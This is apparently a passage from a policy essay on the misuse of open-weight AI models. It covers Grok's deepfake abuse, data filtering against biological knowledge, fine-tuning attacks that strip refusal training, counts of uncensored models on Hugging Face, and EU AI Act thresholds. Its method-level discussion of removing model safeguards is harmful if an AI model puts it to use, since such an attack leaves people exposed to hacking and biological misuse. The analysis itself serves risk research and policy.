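All of this assumes that misuse starts with weights that anyone can download. Grok is an exception, because xAI keeps the model on its own servers. In December 2025 xAI added image editing to Grok on X, which has the same owner. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction and get the altered picture in the same public thread.

Within weeks people were using it to make thousands of sexualised images an hour, though estimates differ. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a figure of more than 6,700 an hour, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 in one hour on 8 January 2026. The estimate of 3 million in 11 days, which came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is an average of

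3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 24) ≈ 11,400 an hour

An average can't be higher than the peak, so the counts must have been based on different definitions or different parts of the service. The group's estimate includes about 23,000 images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls these images CSAM, although "sexualised" can be a broader category than the legal definition of CSAM.

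*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains why the setting matters. Making and spreading a fake used to require finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere else. On X, these four steps became one public reply, with no pause between making the picture and publishing it.

The researchers sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. Software flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a person who reviewed them all confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured. The abuse continued throughout the five weeks. The sample excludes 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed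 some of them. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

Only 42% of the confirmed cases involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. More often the user asked for more revealing clothes or a sexualised outfit, sometimes through several small edits that each looked harmless. A filter that only detects nudity would miss many of these. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, and X could detect this pattern and suspend the accounts.

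The response was slow and partial. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that free users could still reach the model through its website and app. The study by Fontana and colleagues began six weeks after this change, so it shows that the abuse continued but not how much it had fallen. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store, and by April Grok's own app refused to undress a woman in the Tech Transparency Project's test. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit deepfakes on the service.

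In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). In October, Ofcom was still publishing updates on its own investigation (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). The European Commission had also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle argues that the act should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

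Grok shows that large-scale abuse requires neither open weights nor modification by others, since its users needed no adapter, hub or nudify app. Grok was also part of the trade before the new editing feature arrived. Between June and November 2025, it made up 12.9% of model mentions on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied, slightly more than Stable Diffusion's 11.7%, though a mention doesn't prove use.

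Openness makes a difference because no one can refuse a person who runs an open model at home. A company can refuse requests to a closed model, but DALL-E 2 and Grok were both closed and their records differ greatly, which suggests that closed weights protect people only if the company uses its control. Abuse on this scale requires a model that can make the picture, an easy way to use it, and nobody who refuses the request. With open models, several parties together supply these conditions, while on X a single company supplied all of them and could have refused every such request.

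## What the image case implies for more capable open models

Controls on hubs, apps and payments can reduce image abuse even though a skilled person can avoid all of them. This is possible because of four features of the trade:

- Many offenders are casual users, often teenagers, and some of them give up when they meet an obstacle.
- These users need a tool that somebody else has made easy to use.
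- Most suppliers of easy tools depend on app stores, web hosts or payment companies.
- Harm falls roughly in line with volume. An obstacle that prevents half of all fakes spares roughly half of the victims.

Open-weight language models raise other worries. They write code and explain science, and people can connect them to other software to make agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers and governments test them mainly for how much they could help with hacking and biological weapons.

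### Hacking and biology compared with fake images

The entries below are judgements, because nobody has surveyed the people who would misuse a language model in these ways.

| Condition | Fake sexual images | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many casual users | Yes | Yes for fraud and simple attacks, no for the most serious ones | Probably very few |
| Need for convenience | Strong | Strong for beginners, weak for professionals | Weak, since the laboratory work is harder than running a model |
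| Commercial intermediaries | Apps, stores, card companies | Some paid services; cloud companies for the largest models | Cloud companies; firms that make DNA to order |
| Harm falls with volume | Yes | Mostly, except for attacks on vital systems | Hardly, since one success could be a catastrophe |

Hacking partly meets the conditions. A beginner who wants to send convincing scam messages resembles the customer of a nudify app, and may stop if the easiest tool disappears. But a professional group that plans to shut down a hospital network has the time and skill to run a model on its own machines.

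Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so an ordinary user only has to download it. The same happens with image models when thousands of people use one modifier's adapter.

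SDXL runs on a home graphics card, but the largest open-weight language models need a great deal of computing power to run or fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Some of these actors will have to rent computing power, and cloud companies can ask who their customers are. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights if they target the right chokepoints. Computing requirements may limit misuse less over time, because smaller models keep improving.

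The image case applies least well to biology, because someone who wants to make a dangerous virus isn't looking for a consumer app, and removing one from a store would hardly affect them. The best downstream control is probably outside the AI industry. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence before they ship it, a measure that Tse and colleagues list among a society's defences. Like a filter on finished images, this check works regardless of which model the customer used.

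### When one success is enough

Suppose that N people try to misuse a model, and that each has a probability of 0.001 of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.999^N

| People, N | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they illustrate how the same control can succeed against one kind of harm and fail against another. For fake nudes, a measure that cuts N from 10,000 to 1,000 would be a major success, because it removes 90% of the volume. But the same cut lowers the chance of at least one disaster only from nearly 100% to about 63%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the measure would have to stop 99.9% of the people.

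The expected number of disasters does fall by 90%, from ten to one. For harms that a society can absorb and repair, such as most break-ins to company networks, the expected number is the better measure, and the 90% cut is worth having. The chance of at least one disaster matters more when even one would be intolerable. The result also depends on the initial N. If only 100 people were trying, a cut to ten would lower the chance of at least one disaster from 0.095 to 0.01, almost in proportion.

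The calculation overstates the benefit of downstream controls in one respect, because it assumes that everyone has the same chance of success. In practice, obstacles mostly stop the people least able to do serious damage. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the 10,000 are casual users with a one-in-a-million chance each, and that the other 1,000 keep their chance of 0.001. Stopping all 9,000 casual users still cuts volume by 90%, but it lowers the chance that at least one person succeeds only from 0.636 to 0.632.

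The other way to lower the chance is to make each attempt less likely to succeed. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance of a disaster is again about 1%. Unlike reducing N, which acts on the users, this requires changing what the model can do for them, and the developer of an open-weight model has to do that before release.

### Keeping biology out of a language model

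The most encouraging evidence comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For some models, they first removed documents that could teach knowledge related to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

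The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did far worse on these than an unfiltered model, but about as well on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

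With images, a short fine-tune undid most of what Creţu and colleagues' filter had achieved. O'Brien and colleagues suggest why biology could be different. They distinguish precise *knowledge*, which a model can get only from a small part of its training text, from *propensities* such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests, which need no special facts. Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for propensities. A visual idea such as nudity or a pair of glasses does not fit neatly into either group, but a model can evidently learn one from a few hundred pictures, whereas learning virology takes a large body of text.

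O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and their own longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be the real bottleneck, because the makers of the dataset used in the experiment reported spending more than $200,000 on it and its tests. That is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur, but it offers less protection if one well-funded group assembles the text and publishes the finished model.

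The filtered models could also use dangerous information that was given to them in a prompt, for example by a search tool. The researchers reply that a person with such a tool could read the results directly, so the model might add little. This is less convincing for a capable agent, which could find, compare and apply sources that a novice wouldn't understand. A second safeguard, added after training, helped stop the models from using information supplied this way, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

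Their models were small and weak by current standards. They stopped training the unfiltered one once it answered half of the standard biology questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, a much stronger open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. They list 16 unsolved problems, including whether filtering can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is the clearest example. Finding security holes to fix them takes much the same knowledge as finding them to break in, and a model without that knowledge would probably be a worse programmer.

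Later studies have extended the work on filtering:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated steps that actively pushed medical knowledge out of the model while it was still training. In a model with a billion parameters, catching up with an unfiltered model on medical papers then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.
- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of biological models already filter. Evo 2, which models DNA, never saw the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms. The paper treats it as an open question whether results from language models carry over to models of this kind. It also cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from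 larger models.
- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as the safer option as long as safeguards added after training remain weak.

Tamper-resistant methods remain weak. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their methods resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but that when other researchers test such methods, the best resist only several hundred. GIFT, the method for image models, resisted 2,500 steps, but its own developers ran that test, which is a reason for caution.

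### How many modified models the hubs hold

Most developers of open-weight language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, and many people undo that training. Two studies have counted the results on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 language models without safeguards among more than 700,000, or about 1.7%. The hub had flagged 16.5% of them. The second count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026:

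| Type of item | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of them | 8,164 |
| Mixtures with other models | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

The totals are similar, but the studies used different periods and definitions, so they don't confirm each other as well as they seem to. New originals averaged about 89 a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that.

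Each original had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, so a hub that deletes only the original leaves the model available. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so the copying is much more concentrated than the upload of celebrity models on Civitai was. Hugging Face could therefore slow the supply by acting on a few accounts, although other sites also hold copies.

A model without safeguards is not necessarily dangerous. Many people want one for fiction, sexual role play or frank conversation. Of the items that 10a Labs counted, 41% have between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models. The same study found 1,643 applications built on modified models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, the rest as ambiguous. Ordinary chatbots were the largest group, at 37%.

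New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began while models were becoming easier to install, before the jump in new models. 10a Labs concludes that the number of new applications tracks ease of access more than the supply of models. This is the best evidence that convenience matters for language models as it does for image models, and that obstacles at the hubs could reduce everyday misuse. It has little bearing on the rare expert, who does not need a ready-made application.

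### A lead of a few months

How much a developer achieves by withholding weights depends on how soon somebody else publishes a similar model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap in general performance at four to eight months. The closed models' lead does not appear to be growing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

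In June 2026 an AISI official warned that open models might soon match the hacking abilities of Mythos, a powerful closed model from Anthropic (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). When they do, they may have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

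If an open model comes out six months after a comparable closed one, some attackers may not have to wait that long. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes between the gap in release dates, the time a particular group needs to find a substitute, and the time defenders need to put protection in place. Keeping a closed model's weights private doesn't delay criminals who can get what they want from the closed model itself. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gains little from six months' warning. The delay is most useful if software companies use it to find and fix the faults that the next open model will be able to exploit.

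Some developers now take more care over releases. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company placed below its "High" level of biological risk. Of the ten most-downloaded language model families that Casper and colleagues reviewed in October 2025, only gpt-oss had a published test of this kind, and none of the developers reported a staged release.

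The Chinese company Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, says it released GLM-5.3 in stages. By its own account, it first let selected security organisations examine the model, then let other customers use it on hosted computers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is a notable change from GLM-5.2. In the United States, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the release of two open-weight models called Inkling. The company says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and that it is studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

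China's government could affect the gap between open and closed models more than any single company could. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both open-source AI and stronger control of its risks. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it restricted releases, the gap could widen again, because the leading open models are now mostly Chinese.

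### Marginal risk and the case for openness

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right question is how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They call this the marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method, here with a hacking agent as the example:

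1. Describe the threat, such as a criminal group that breaks into hospitals and demands a ransom.
2. Estimate how often this happens without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as backups and software updates.
4. Show how many more or worse attacks the open model would make possible.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the extra attacks.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

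When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including NCII and biological weapons, they found that most did not clearly measure marginal risk. The criticism was fair and still applies to much of the research on images, but it describes the evidence of early 2024, when the models were much weaker. According to AISI's trends report, the best models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving problems in the laboratory.

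Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases add up. For example, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total, since 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as the models of two years earlier.

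Tse and colleagues accept the idea of marginal risk but want a wider margin of safety for open weights. They argue that a developer should judge a model by what a capable team could turn it into, and that an ability tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. They sort models into three zones: full release, restricted or staged release, and no release until a new evaluation. This standard is stricter than waiting for proof of harm. It seems right for biology, where that proof could be an epidemic. For most image models and ordinary hacking tools, a developer has more room to learn from experience, although the first victims suffer real harm in the process.

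The case for openness is strong for nearly every model below the most dangerous level. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a language that large firms neglect can adapt one themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights stop a few companies from deciding for everyone what a model may do, and let outsiders check a developer's claims. Defenders can also use open models to look for faults in their own software. Tse and colleagues caution that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers. That is plausible for software, which a company can sometimes repair in a day, but much less so for disease, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

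Duties on hubs would help mainly with casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removal by a hub as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. In the invented example with 9,000 casual users and 1,000 capable ones, a perfect hub would stop only the casual users. Hubs could enforce such a duty more easily for language models than for likeness adapters, because a moderator can check whether a model refuses dangerous questions without creating an intimate image of anyone. But checking thousands of uploads is expensive, and a model that never refuses may still be unable to give dangerous answers.

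### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (summarised in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

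A typical adapter comes nowhere near this. According to BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, a text-to-image model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. For a model that only just qualifies, the threshold for a modifier is

⅓ × 10²³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

Suppose someone trains a likeness adapter in 15 minutes, the shortest time that its makers advertise, on a home graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a high but realistic speed. The training takes

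900 seconds × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶ operations

which is about 370,000 times too little. The same card would have to run for more than ten years to reach the threshold. For a larger original model the gap is wider still.

Serious attempts to change a language model also fall below the threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the attack used 0.055% as much computing as the original training, or one six-hundredth of the threshold. If a safeguard forced the attacker to use 20 times as many tokens, the figure would still be only about 1%.

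The Commission itself expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold. The rule spares small companies and hobbyists the paperwork required of large developers, and the EU's ban on nudify tools applies separately. But the amount of computing a modification uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A threshold low enough to cover a 15-minute likeness adapter would also cover harmless adapters. Removing a powerful language model's safeguards may take less computing than teaching it to write in Welsh. The Commission can still assess modifications below the threshold case by case, and it would do better to start with those that remove safeguards from the most capable models.
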